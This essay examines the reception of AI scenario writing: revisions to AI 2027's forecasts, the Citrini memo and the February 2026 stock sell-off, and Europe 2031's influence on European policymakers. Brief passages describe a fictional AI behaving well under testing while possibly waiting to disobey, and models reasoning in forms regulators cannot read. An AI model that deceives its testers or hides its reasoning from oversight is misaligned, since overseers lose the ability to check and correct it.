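In November 2025 the authors added a note to the opening of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years and "never", with no year getting as much as 20%. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, because the total reaches only 45% by the end of 2028. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that the event won't have happened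 by the end of 2027.

The difference is natural when many things can delay a technology. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. A writer who includes only likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is 66% (1 − 0.7^3). The scenario therefore describes a world with unusually few interruptions.

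Marcus and Krishnan were right that the forecasts had changed, and the later dates weakened the case for expecting these events in 2027. The title *AI 2027* is also partly to blame for the confusion, because it uses the authors' most likely year. But a later median doesn't refute a scenario whose authors already had medians beyond 2027. In January 2026 they published a post to correct common misunderstandings about how their forecasts had changed.

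| When | What the authors forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's median is 2030 |
| July 2025 | A revised model puts the median 1.5 years later |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is 2029; Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
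| November 2026 | All the update's authors think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

The rows concern slightly different milestones, and a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so the change since early 2026 is even larger than it looks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first part of that change to AI agents' faster progress in programming. Its subtitle is "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly but used better evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

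A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. If she knew her next revision would be towards later dates, she should make it now. The forecast dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is consistent with this, though that is little comfort to anyone who had to plan around them.

### Predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first entries with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

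| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| AI personal assistants appear but don't catch on widely | Correct |
| Programming agents take instructions through Slack or Teams | Agents became more independent, but few people used them that way |

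The worst prediction was for test scores, which AI 2027 expected to rise by 13 points but which rose by only 2.5. The revenue forecast, which critics might have thought the most obvious part of a sales pitch, was slightly too low. Its authors also found a mistake in a graph they had published. AI's progress on long programming tasks was about as fast as their model actually implied, but only two-thirds as fast as the curve on the website showed.

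The authors gave these marks themselves, and some of the verdicts on the story's descriptions are matters of judgement. Someone could reasonably be stricter about whether AI systems in 2025 "function more like employees". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. He isn't neutral either, but this prediction came true.

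### A plan instead of a prediction

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, which it describes as a recommendation, "not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to prevent this and verify that both are complying. They spend the next ten years learning to control advanced AI and spreading its benefits, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even in this slower scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

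*AI 2040* offers its treaty as something to aim for, so it is a poor objection that the two governments probably won't sign it. A better objection would be that the treaty wouldn't work even if they did, perhaps because one side could hide a data centre. Lawfare uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by working out in detail how it would operate. For example, an official who reads that inspectors must visit every large data centre can ask who employs them and what happens when a guard turns them away.

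*AI 2027* was mostly about *p* in the earlier calculation, the chance of a catastrophe, while *AI 2040* is about *r*, the share of the risk that a policy would remove. Research on fear in health messages suggests that *AI 2027* needed to cover *r* as well. It isn't clear who will read *AI 2040*, though. When Toby Tremlett opened a discussion thread on it for members of the effective altruism movement (Tremlett, 2026), the first person to reply had never understood who such scenarios were for and doubted that politicians cared.

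### November 2026

The plan's starting date soon seemed too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They want an immediate pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement.

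Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that a combined test score of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The test scores of 2025 were behind the scenario, but this measure tracks how much AI is helping to build AI, so it can still be ahead.

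The evidence leaves a lot of room for error. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, points out that the 80% is a subjective guess and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests would put the 1.9 anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to check the measurement as well as change the forecast. But several simpler extrapolations in the update also gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on one number.

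On 11 November, the same day Wennerberg complained in an essay about calm prophets of doom, Kokotajlo shared the forecast on X and wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. Others reacted differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also includes a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

### Readers who called it fiction

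Readers who dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction were right that its companies, spies and committee meetings are invented and that its exact sequence of events was never likely. They were also right to distrust the feeling of inevitability that a well-told story produces. In the first year, they could point out that AI was progressing more slowly than in the story.

Some readers dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, mistakenly treating its genre as a reason to reject its predictions. Someone who did so in April 2025 had no reason to check whether OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion or whether coding agents would spread, and both happened. Readers who disagreed with particular steps did better. Newman's point about bottlenecks and Johnson's about the shape of a curve would have been just as relevant if *AI 2027* had contained only tables. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* wished that more critics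 would write their own scenarios so that people could compare them with *AI 2027*. One reader wrote a scenario in which a crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delayed the intelligence explosion into the 2030s.

Readers can infer little about the race ending from the accuracy of the dates. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been right about its abilities, but it might not share Agent-4's motives. Good behaviour wouldn't prove its motives were safe, either. In the story, OpenBrain's staff test Agent-3 for months, and the results are consistent with a machine that has accepted its instructions or one that is waiting for a better moment to disobey.

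## The Citrini memo and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm, Citrini, published a scenario commonly known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Readers could act on it by trading stocks as soon as the New York Stock Exchange opened the next morning, whereas readers who wanted to act on *AI 2027* had to find someone who would take a bet or a politician who would listen.

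Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on two disastrous years. It is written as a macro memo, a kind of report on the economy that investors read every day. It puts stock-exchange codes after company names and attributes invented headlines, set in capitals, to Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. *AI 2027* used the invented companies OpenBrain and DeepCent, but the companies in the memo are real, so a reader convinced by the passage about the delivery company DoorDash could sell its shares.

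In the preface, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". At the end, the firm reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and says it is certain that some of these events won't happen. Fortune (2026) noted the disclaimer but warned that people might still come to treat the story as fact. The experiments with labels on a murder story suggest this worry was reasonable.

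### From coding agents to a mortgage crisis

The memo's main assumption about AI is that an agent can do most office work and keeps getting cheaper. Its story starts from tools that existed in late 2025, which let a competent programmer copy the main functions of a commercial software product within weeks. Companies that buy software use this as a threat, and one gets a 30% discount. ServiceNow also loses sales because it charges clients for each employee who uses its software, so when its clients cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

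Other companies do the same. One used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Cuts like this let the AI industry keep growing in the memo while the rest of the economy shrinks.

Meanwhile, consumers let agents do their shopping, which hurts companies that profit from people's habits and impatience. Citrini calls DoorDash the "poster child" for this, since a hungry person opens the app on her home screen, while an agent checks twenty rival services for the lowest fee. Agents also look for ways to avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.

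People who lose their jobs spend less. In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3–4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that drivers' wages fall. Companies with weaker sales then replace more of their staff with AI to protect profits, in what Citrini calls a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

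In the scenario's last steps, software companies default on loans that turn out to have been financed partly by life insurance customers' savings, and markets crash in November 2027. Then homeowners with excellent credit records start to miss payments, which raises doubts about $13 trillion of mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

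### Monday 23 February

The memo had tens of millions of views on X by the time the market opened, according to *Technology is rain* (Gouws, 2026), though a view may be only a glance.

The Dow Jones index fell 821 points (1.7%) that Monday, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) described the market as in "free fall". The title of Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* attributed the whole loss to the memo. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

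The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) attributed the day's fall to a rise in tariffs and a continuing fear of AI competition, and did not mention the memo. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, and he had announced a new 10% tariff on imports from around the world. On Saturday he raised it to 15%. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* also put tariffs first.

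The timing doesn't show whether the tariff or the memo mattered more, because investors could have known about both before Monday's opening. Even so, the S&P 500 rose briefly that morning before it fell, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a midday note by a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers.

Investors were already afraid of AI before Citrini published its memo about 2028. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell by 1.6% as people sold shares in companies that AI might harm, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That fall was bigger than the one on 23 February. Sosnick describes a run of such sell-offs, which had moved from software companies to insurance brokers, wealth managers, estate agents and haulage firms.

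FT Alphaville, the *Financial Times*'s finance blog, made fun of the search for a cause of the market's fall by looking up how American shares moved when other dystopian fiction came out. Slashdot's *Which Piece of Speculative Fiction Had the Greatest Single-Day Stock Market Impact?* (2026) quotes the results. American shares fell 1.11% on the day *The Matrix* opened in 1999, slightly more than the 1.04% after the memo, and rose 1.66% when *Her* came out. Moves of this size are common enough that some will coincide with film releases by chance.

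### IBM and DoorDash

Individual companies are more informative than the index, because some of them had news of their own.

| Company | Change on Monday | Does the memo name it? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13% | No | Anthropic announced that its coding tool can modernise COBOL programs |
| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | No | Anthropic had a new tool that finds security flaws in software |
| KKR | −8.9% | Yes | Another lender, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals |
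| American Express | −7.2% | Yes | – |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes | – |

Many banks still rely on COBOL, an old programming language, and run it mostly on IBM's computers. If AI can rewrite these programs cheaply, IBM's customers may leave. IBM's stock had its worst day since October 2000. The Edge Singapore attributes this to Anthropic's announcement, but connects the falls in DoorDash and American Express with the memo. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* makes the same distinction between IBM and American Express. Small's article, however, says that stocks named in the report had tanked, then lists Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which Citrini named.

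The 6.6% fall in DoorDash's shares is the best evidence that the memo had an effect. Slashdot's *Viral Doomsday Report Lays Bare Wall Street's Deep Anxiety About AI Future* (2026) quotes a press report that links the fall to the memo's "poster child" passage. It is hard to see why a tariff on imports would make a restaurant delivery company's shares fall six times as much as the average large company's. Even if DoorDash usually moves twice as much as the market, that would explain only about 2 of the 6.6 percentage points.

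KKR is a harder case because, although it appears in the memo's chapter on risky loans, *Stock Market Update*, a running commentary on the day's trading, also mentions the restrictions at Blue Owl, which would worry shareholders in any similar lender.

### An event study of the same week

Economists try to isolate the effect of news with an *event study*. They estimate how a share normally moves with a benchmark, use this to predict its return around the event, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return. If a share normally moves as much as its benchmark, and falls by 7% on a day when the benchmark falls by 2%, its abnormal return is −5%.

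*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports a study of 31 firms, designed around the COBOL news, not the memo. From 23 to 25 February, eight firms that maintain old computer systems, including IBM, had an average abnormal return of −6.4%. The average for sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies was −2.6%. Without Monday the 23rd, the averages were −0.9% and +0.3%, so nearly all of the fall came on that day.

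The study attributes its result to Anthropic, but Monday was also the first trading day after the memo and the new tariff. The sixteen financial firms include American Express and Capital One, which both appear in the memo. The benchmark is also a problem because it consists of seven software and internet companies, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, the first big casualty in Citrini's story. If the memo pushed down all software shares, the results would not show that part of its effect.

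Shares of firms that wrote more about old systems in their official filings did not fall significantly more than shares of other firms of the same type, which fits the COBOL explanation badly. With only 31 firms, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

A study of the memo would face some of the same problems. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) argue in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the model of normal returns in a standard event study is almost certainly wrong, and that this can lead to the wrong answer even with a great deal of data. The problem matters most when markets are volatile, or when the timing of the news depends on the state of the market. Citrini published the memo during a wave of fear about AI, and probably because of it.

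### What prices did next

On Tuesday the S&P 500 regained 0.8%, according to Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*. By 30 March it stood at 6,344, well below its close of 6,838 on 23 February, the day of the sell-off, but WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026) attributes that day's fall to oil prices and the war with Iran. NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as Dow, S&P 500 and Nasdaq Close Lower Monday* (2026) gives the 17 August close as 7,745, which is 13% above the 23 February close.

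This recovery does not refute the memo. In Citrini's story, the layoffs of 2026 raise profits, and the S&P 500 climbs to nearly 8,000 by October before anything goes wrong. An investor who believed the whole memo should have bought shares other than DoorDash's in February and planned to sell them in the autumn. The people who sold shares across the market on Monday were therefore either thinking about the tariff or reacting more to the memo's mood than to its dates.

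### Selling without believing

A share price reflects unlikely outcomes as well as the one investors think most likely. Suppose an investor thinks a DoorDash share is worth $100 if the business survives and $30 if AI agents ruin it. If she gives ruin a 5% chance, the share is worth $96.50 to her (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 30). Then she reads the memo, decides she had not thought enough about agents, and raises the chance to 14%. The share is now worth $90.20 to her, or 6.5% less, although she still thinks DoorDash will probably survive. The real share fell by almost exactly that percentage.

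A smaller change in investors' beliefs could explain the fall in the whole market. In the memo, the S&P 500 falls to about 4,960 (38% below 8,000), which is 28% below its level on the Friday before the sell-off. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of this outcome from 2% to 6%, they would have cut their valuation of the index by about 1.1% (0.28 × 4 percentage points). Even if the memo had caused all of Monday's fall, its readers could still have been 94% sure that the scenario would not happen.

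Other sellers may not have changed their minds. Suppose a trader thinks the memo is nonsense but sees it everywhere on Sunday night. He thinks there is a 60% chance that other people's selling will push DoorDash down 5% the next day, and a 40% chance that the share will rise 1%. On average he expects a fall of 2.6%, so it makes sense to sell at the opening and buy the shares back later. John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick.

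At midday on Monday, Sosnick told clients in a note that the cause of the sell-off was "said to be" Citrini's report. He had never heard of the firm before that day, and he had read only news articles about the report because he couldn't get access to the report itself. An investor who acted on such a note would have been relying on a strategist's summary of news articles about how other investors had responded to a story.

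If people sold mainly because they expected others to sell, the price should recover once the rush is over, but if they sold because they had raised their estimate of the danger, it should stay down, since they have no reason to buy back the next day. Expedia, a travel booking company of the kind that AI agents replace early in the memo, fell by 7% on Monday and rose by 5% on Tuesday, regaining about two thirds of its loss. IBM, whose shares fell because of a real product, regained about a fifth. This is what one would expect if the memo had frightened investors briefly and they had learned something from the product, but the comparison covers only two companies over two days.

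Selling is not clear evidence of alarm in either case, if alarm means acting more strongly than the evidence supports. The investor with the 14% estimate may have been right to raise it. Keeping her remaining shares would not be complacent either, since at the new price they are worth what she could sell them for.

### The economists reply

On Tuesday the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). It begins with current data showing that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and with surveys showing no surge in the share of people who use AI at work every day. These figures suggest that the crisis had not begun, as Citrini itself had said.

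Citadel Securities has a stronger reply to the claim that the loop has no brake. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than the world now uses, so the price of computing would rise. Once an agent cost more than the employee, companies would stop replacing people. In the memo, an agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so its price could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper choice. A smaller rise would be enough if the agent cost more than $200 a month to begin with, so anyone who doubts that figure has good reason to expect a brake.

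Another objection in the rebuttal is that the story gets its accounting wrong. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output grows while consumers spend less, the other three together must grow by more than consumption falls. Citrini's story includes such a period, and uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

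The memo's own numbers make this objection look serious. It puts consumption at 70% of GDP, so a 5% fall in consumption would remove 3.5% of GDP, or about $1.1 trillion. In the story, the biggest technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres ($600–800 billion a year), but by Citadel Securities' count, AI investment in 2026 was already $650 billion. The increase is much too small to offset the lost consumption, so something else, perhaps spending by newly rich shareholders, would have to grow a great deal. The objection doesn't apply to the later part of the story, because GDP is falling by then.

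The economist Paul Krugman focuses on the same weakness in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepts that AI might destroy whole industries quickly, as streaming destroyed video rental shops, but he can't think of a case where this caused a general crisis. Workers and investors who lose money spend less, but if AI makes things cheaper, everyone else can afford more, so total spending need not fall.

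Krugman allows one exception. If the losers were deep in debt, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Suppose the Salesforce manager's mortgage costs $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. That was manageable on her $180,000 salary, but it is more than her whole income as a driver. Krugman says there is no evidence of debt on the necessary scale. Much of the Citrini memo is about such debt, including loans to software companies and $13 trillion of mortgages, so the disagreement is about how many borrowers would lose income, how much they would lose, and how fast.

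The economist Anil Kashyap also objects to the scenario's speed, saying in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* that Citrini had large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The centre asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain. The question covered only the early part of Citrini's story, leaving out layoffs, mortgages and the wider economy, and most of the experts did not reject even that part.

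Bloch, a critic of the memo, answered it with another story, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*. He copied the memo's form, including its disclaimer, and reached the opposite ending from what he called the same premise. Readers of both can see that capable agents alone don't determine whether there is a crash.

### Why the replies came late

All these replies came after the price had moved, partly because selling a share takes seconds, while a strategist needs hours to find the data on job advertisements and chart it. The memo appeared on a Sunday, so there was less than a day to answer it before trading began.

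Hardly anyone would have written a rebuttal to the memo if share prices had held steady. Financial newsletters publish gloomy scenarios all the time, and economists can't answer each of them. The sell-off gave critics a reason to answer this one, and an audience. Gouws recalls that a number of responses appeared in the days that followed, some of which seemed to be written by AI.

Despite the delay, doubters could still have influenced the market on Monday. An investor who thought the memo was foolish could buy DoorDash shares from someone frightened by it, without publishing anything. Every share sold that day had a buyer. The price fell because buyers wanted a discount, perhaps because they half believed the story or could see how many people wanted to sell.

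### The Martians of 1938

Krugman's title refers to the evening of 30 October 1938, when Orson Welles broadcast H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* on the radio as news bulletins about a Martian invasion. In Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked, packed into churches, fled their homes and jammed telephone switchboards. He thinks the Depression and the approach of war had made them ready to panic, and that tariffs and the threat of a war with Iran had done the same to investors in 2026.

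Historians have become sceptical about the panic over Welles's programme. In a 2013 *Slate* article, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that the panic was too small to measure on the night. A ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that evening. Only 2% said they were listening to the programme, and none of them called it a news broadcast. Newspapers were losing advertisers to radio, which gave them a motive to show that it was irresponsible, and they turned scattered anecdotes into a national panic.

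The evidence for a large panic comes mostly from Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist. In a 1940 book, he estimated that six million people had heard the broadcast and that at least a million had been frightened or disturbed. He relied on a poll taken weeks later, after newspapers had made the programme famous, so some people may have wrongly remembered hearing it. Listeners could also have been disturbed without panicking. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read the letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the government and found that some had been terrified, but most of the letters came from people who had not been fooled.

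Even the jammed switchboards are doubtful evidence of panic. Someone who telephones a newspaper to ask whether Martians have landed in New Jersey is checking the premise before acting on it, as Reagan did after *WarGames*.

If few people panicked in 1938, there is less panic for that year's anxious mood to explain. The comparison with 2026 is still somewhat useful, because in both cases people readily believed that a story had frightened many other people. The Dow's 800-point drop was only about 1.6%, but it sounds enormous to anyone who doesn't know that the index stood near 50,000. The market as a whole did not collapse. Investors bought shares in companies that seemed safe from AI, and Walmart rose by 2.3%.

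The two audiences also differ in that an investor can sell because of a story she considers 94% likely to be wrong, whereas a family that flees its home from Martians must believe in them, at least for a few minutes. Showing mass alarm among investors would require knowing how many sold, whether they had read the memo and how probable they thought its scenario was. Brokers' records could provide some of this information and a survey the rest. A fall in the share price isn't enough evidence, because a few large funds can move the price by several per cent while most shareholders do nothing.

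## Europe 2031 and European policymakers

In June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, a group of Europeans, set out to reach politicians with *Europe 2031*. In about 18,000 words, *Europe 2031* describes how Europe loses control of its own future because it depends on American AI. Unlike an investor with shares to sell, a politician who takes a story seriously has to persuade other politicians and officials before much happens.

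Seven people wrote the Europe 2031 scenario, and the journalist Tom Chivers turned what the others call a "dry scenario" into a story. In their Q&A (Europe 2031, 2026), they say that members of the group have advised political leaders, co-written the national AI strategies of Germany and the Netherlands, and invested in European AI companies. They took no money from the AI industry and did most of the work in their free time.

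### Caroline and her colleagues

The story follows two friends who text each other as Europe's position gets worse. Caroline Dubois is a 28-year-old French official in the European Commission's trade department, and Christian Vogt is a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The chapters from January 2025 to June 2026 place them among real events. Europe 2031 then tells readers that it is starting to speculate, and replaces the real AI companies with invented ones: Atlas in America, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

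Europe 2031 marks where its facts stop more clearly than most scenarios do. But its factual chapters also make Caroline look good. In 2025 her colleagues call AI a bubble, while she correctly suspects that AI agents that write code will matter a great deal. By the time the speculation begins, readers have watched the sceptics lose several arguments and may trust Caroline about 2029 as well. A real official with her record would have earned some of that trust, but Caroline's correct guesses were written in 2026, when the outcome was already known.

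### What readers have to grant

The second half depends on several stipulated capabilities.

| Date in the story | Stipulated capability | What follows in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best American one of April 2026 | Criminals lock hospitals and regional governments out of their systems |
| August 2028 | Models reason in lists of numbers that nobody can read | Regulators lose a way to check what models are doing |
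| November 2028 | AI agents more than double the pace of American labs' algorithmic progress | Helios falls further behind |
| February 2030 | Models learn on the job, as employees do | More office jobs are at risk |
| June 2030 | Atlas solves the last software problems of general-purpose robots | Atlas buys European car factories to build them |
| March 2031 | A model breaks into every European channel it can find | American negotiators know each leader's secrets |

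The political assumptions matter at least as much. In the scenario, the United States reserves most of its AI capacity for itself and close allies in April 2029. About 100 other countries, including most of Europe, have to share 25% of it. European customers alone already use nearly that much, so if the other countries together want as much as Europe does, Europe's supply falls by about half. The AI companies lose no revenue because computing power is so scarce that they can sell the withheld capacity to Americans or use it themselves.

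In the scenario's 2031, Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips. The Americans need those machines, which should give Europe leverage, but the United States has collected enough of them, and enough maintenance know-how, to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without American AI. Europe might be able to refuse if the United States lacked this advantage, but "Europe 2031" mentions it in only one sentence, which a reader caught up in the ultimatum could easily miss.

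### Dinner in Paris

The February 2030 chapter of *Europe 2031* moves from machines that learn on the job to Caroline's younger brother, who finished a master's degree in logistics the previous summer and has been looking for work ever since. They have dinner in Paris once a month, and she pays. He asks her whether he should retrain. There is a shortage of nurses, but he dislikes the sight of blood. Caroline doesn't know what to tell him, and she lets him change the subject.

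The scene reduces affective distance by leaving out almost everything unfamiliar. No AI is present, and the events could take place in almost any year. Most readers have known somebody who couldn't find a job, while few have an opinion about how America should share out its AI capacity.

The scene doesn't argue that machines will learn on the job by 2030, or that this is why the brother is unemployed. Elsewhere in the chapter, Europe 2031 attributes unemployment to several causes, including expensive AI, foreign competition and companies too deep in crisis to create jobs. The scene also gives no reason to think that a different policy in 2026 would have got the brother hired. A reader who finishes it convinced that Europe needs more data centres has either taken these steps in the argument from other parts of the story or skipped them.

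Caroline's other losses come in the epilogue, set in 2034. She has left the Commission and lives in New Mexico on Christian's money. Her mother has died, which "Europe 2031" mentions in half a sentence without giving a cause. Readers may still feel the death as part of the same decline as the riots and the failed negotiations, because they read about them all in the same pages.

The authors wanted this kind of involvement. They write that reading about AI in the abstract is different from being able to "feel it in your bones". Juijn says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI* (2026) that they hoped to "wake up the European continent". Another author, Dada, warns in her newsletter post *Europe 2031* that without boldness "we will all end up like Caroline", ashamed and angry. Officials in Brussels are especially close to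 Caroline's situation, since they have her job and perhaps a similar director. It is less certain that the feeling changes minds, since in the experiment by Ward's team, stories about one victim raised concern only slightly more than statistics did.

Emotion also changes the lesson of the epilogue. An AI interviewer asks Caroline what went wrong. She answers calmly that there were no villains, that leaders responded to their incentives, and that anyone who had done more might have lost office to populists who would have undone it all. The interviewer accepts the analysis but doubts that she believes it. She loses her temper, blames the leaders for cowardice and insists that Europe could have succeeded, but never answers her own point about the populists. The summary of Europe 2031 matches her calm answer, calling the failure one of "incentives and institutions, not of individuals". A politician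 who reads only that summary may feel excused, but probably won't after reading the epilogue.

### Leverage

Europe 2031 argues that Europe should stop trying to be self-sufficient and instead make itself hard to do without. It recommends building far more data centres on European soil, partly with American companies. It also calls for an alliance with countries such as Japan, Canada and the UK, Danish-style labour laws that make dismissal easier but support people who lose their jobs, and investment in robotics. Its last recommendation is a positive vision of life with AI, which it admits it does not provide.

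The first recommendation calls for an enormous increase in Europe's AI computing capacity. Europe has about 5% of the world total, and Caroline thinks it could have reached 15 or 20% in five years. The world total is almost doubling every year. If it doubled five times, it would be 32 times as large, and Europe would need 96 times its present capacity to triple its share. Better chips would supply part of the increase, but Caroline still talks of building "like a country at war".

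Unlike many frightening texts about AI, Europe 2031 lists measures to take, which health research suggests is wise. But Caroline doubts that any politician could have passed them and kept their career. A minister could therefore finish reading with the belief that the measures would work but that she can't carry them out.

The plot of Europe 2031 leaves out human extinction, though its authors say on their question page that they also believe AI could lead to it. They thank Philip Trippenbach, whose message tests had ranked jobs first and existential risk last, for feedback. Whether or not he influenced the choice, the story's jobless brother fits his results better than a machine takeover would.

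### Who read it

Most of the evidence that powerful people read *Europe 2031* is second-hand. In Gizmodo, Mike Pearl cites a Guardian report of 20 June that the story had fed "a feverish discussion" of Europe's technological independence around the G7 talks, that members of the European Parliament had read it, and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. Pearl's summary names none of these people. The story could have "informed" the diplomats' talks by shaping the agenda or only by being mentioned in passing.

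In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Schaefer (2026) calls Europe 2031 the talk of the town in Brussels technology circles. In AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), the organisers of a September workshop say that Europe's capitals debated the scenario intensely, but their speaker, Philip Fox, co-wrote it. The scenario also reached readers outside politics, since an Austrian news magazine published a German version in July (Chivers, 2026, *Europe2031*).

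The strongest evidence comes from the Netherlands. On 17 June, six days after *Europe 2031* was published, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, two members of the lower house from the liberal party D66, sent the government written questions about the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Tweede Kamer, 2026). In question 12 they named the scenario and asked whether the government knew of it. In question 13 they asked whether the government agreed with one of its findings. The state secretary for economic affairs answered on 31 August in a twelve-page letter (Aerdts, 2026).

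The letter's title refers to the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models, which was the main reason for the questions. Two days after *Europe 2031* appeared, the American government had told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its latest model, Fable. The two members would very likely have asked about the shutdown even without the scenario. They also asked how their government would speed up the development of a top-level European alternative, perhaps by working more with the French company Mistral, but Juijn thinks Europe should assume by default that it has lost the competition in large language models. The members may have shared the scenario's alarm without accepting all of its advice.

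Two Dutch motions from the same weeks are not further evidence that policymakers responded to *Europe 2031*. On 16 June, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to help create the conditions for leading AI models in Europe. They argued that access to AI must not depend on decisions by other countries, and that democracies have an interest in technological sovereignty. In July, Dassen (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, called for an extra European summit on AI after the cabinet said it saw no need for one. Dassen may have read *Europe 2031*, but the motion cites the speed of AI development, and the shutdown of Fable had given every member of parliament a reason to worry.

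### Starting from the ending

Pearl thinks such stories have a bad influence on the world. He argues that a speculative writer picks an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, inventing only the steps needed to reach it. He complains from experience that readers take the story as a prediction anyway. Readers of his own book told him he had scared them and asked him for advice, although he had warned them not to base decisions on the book.

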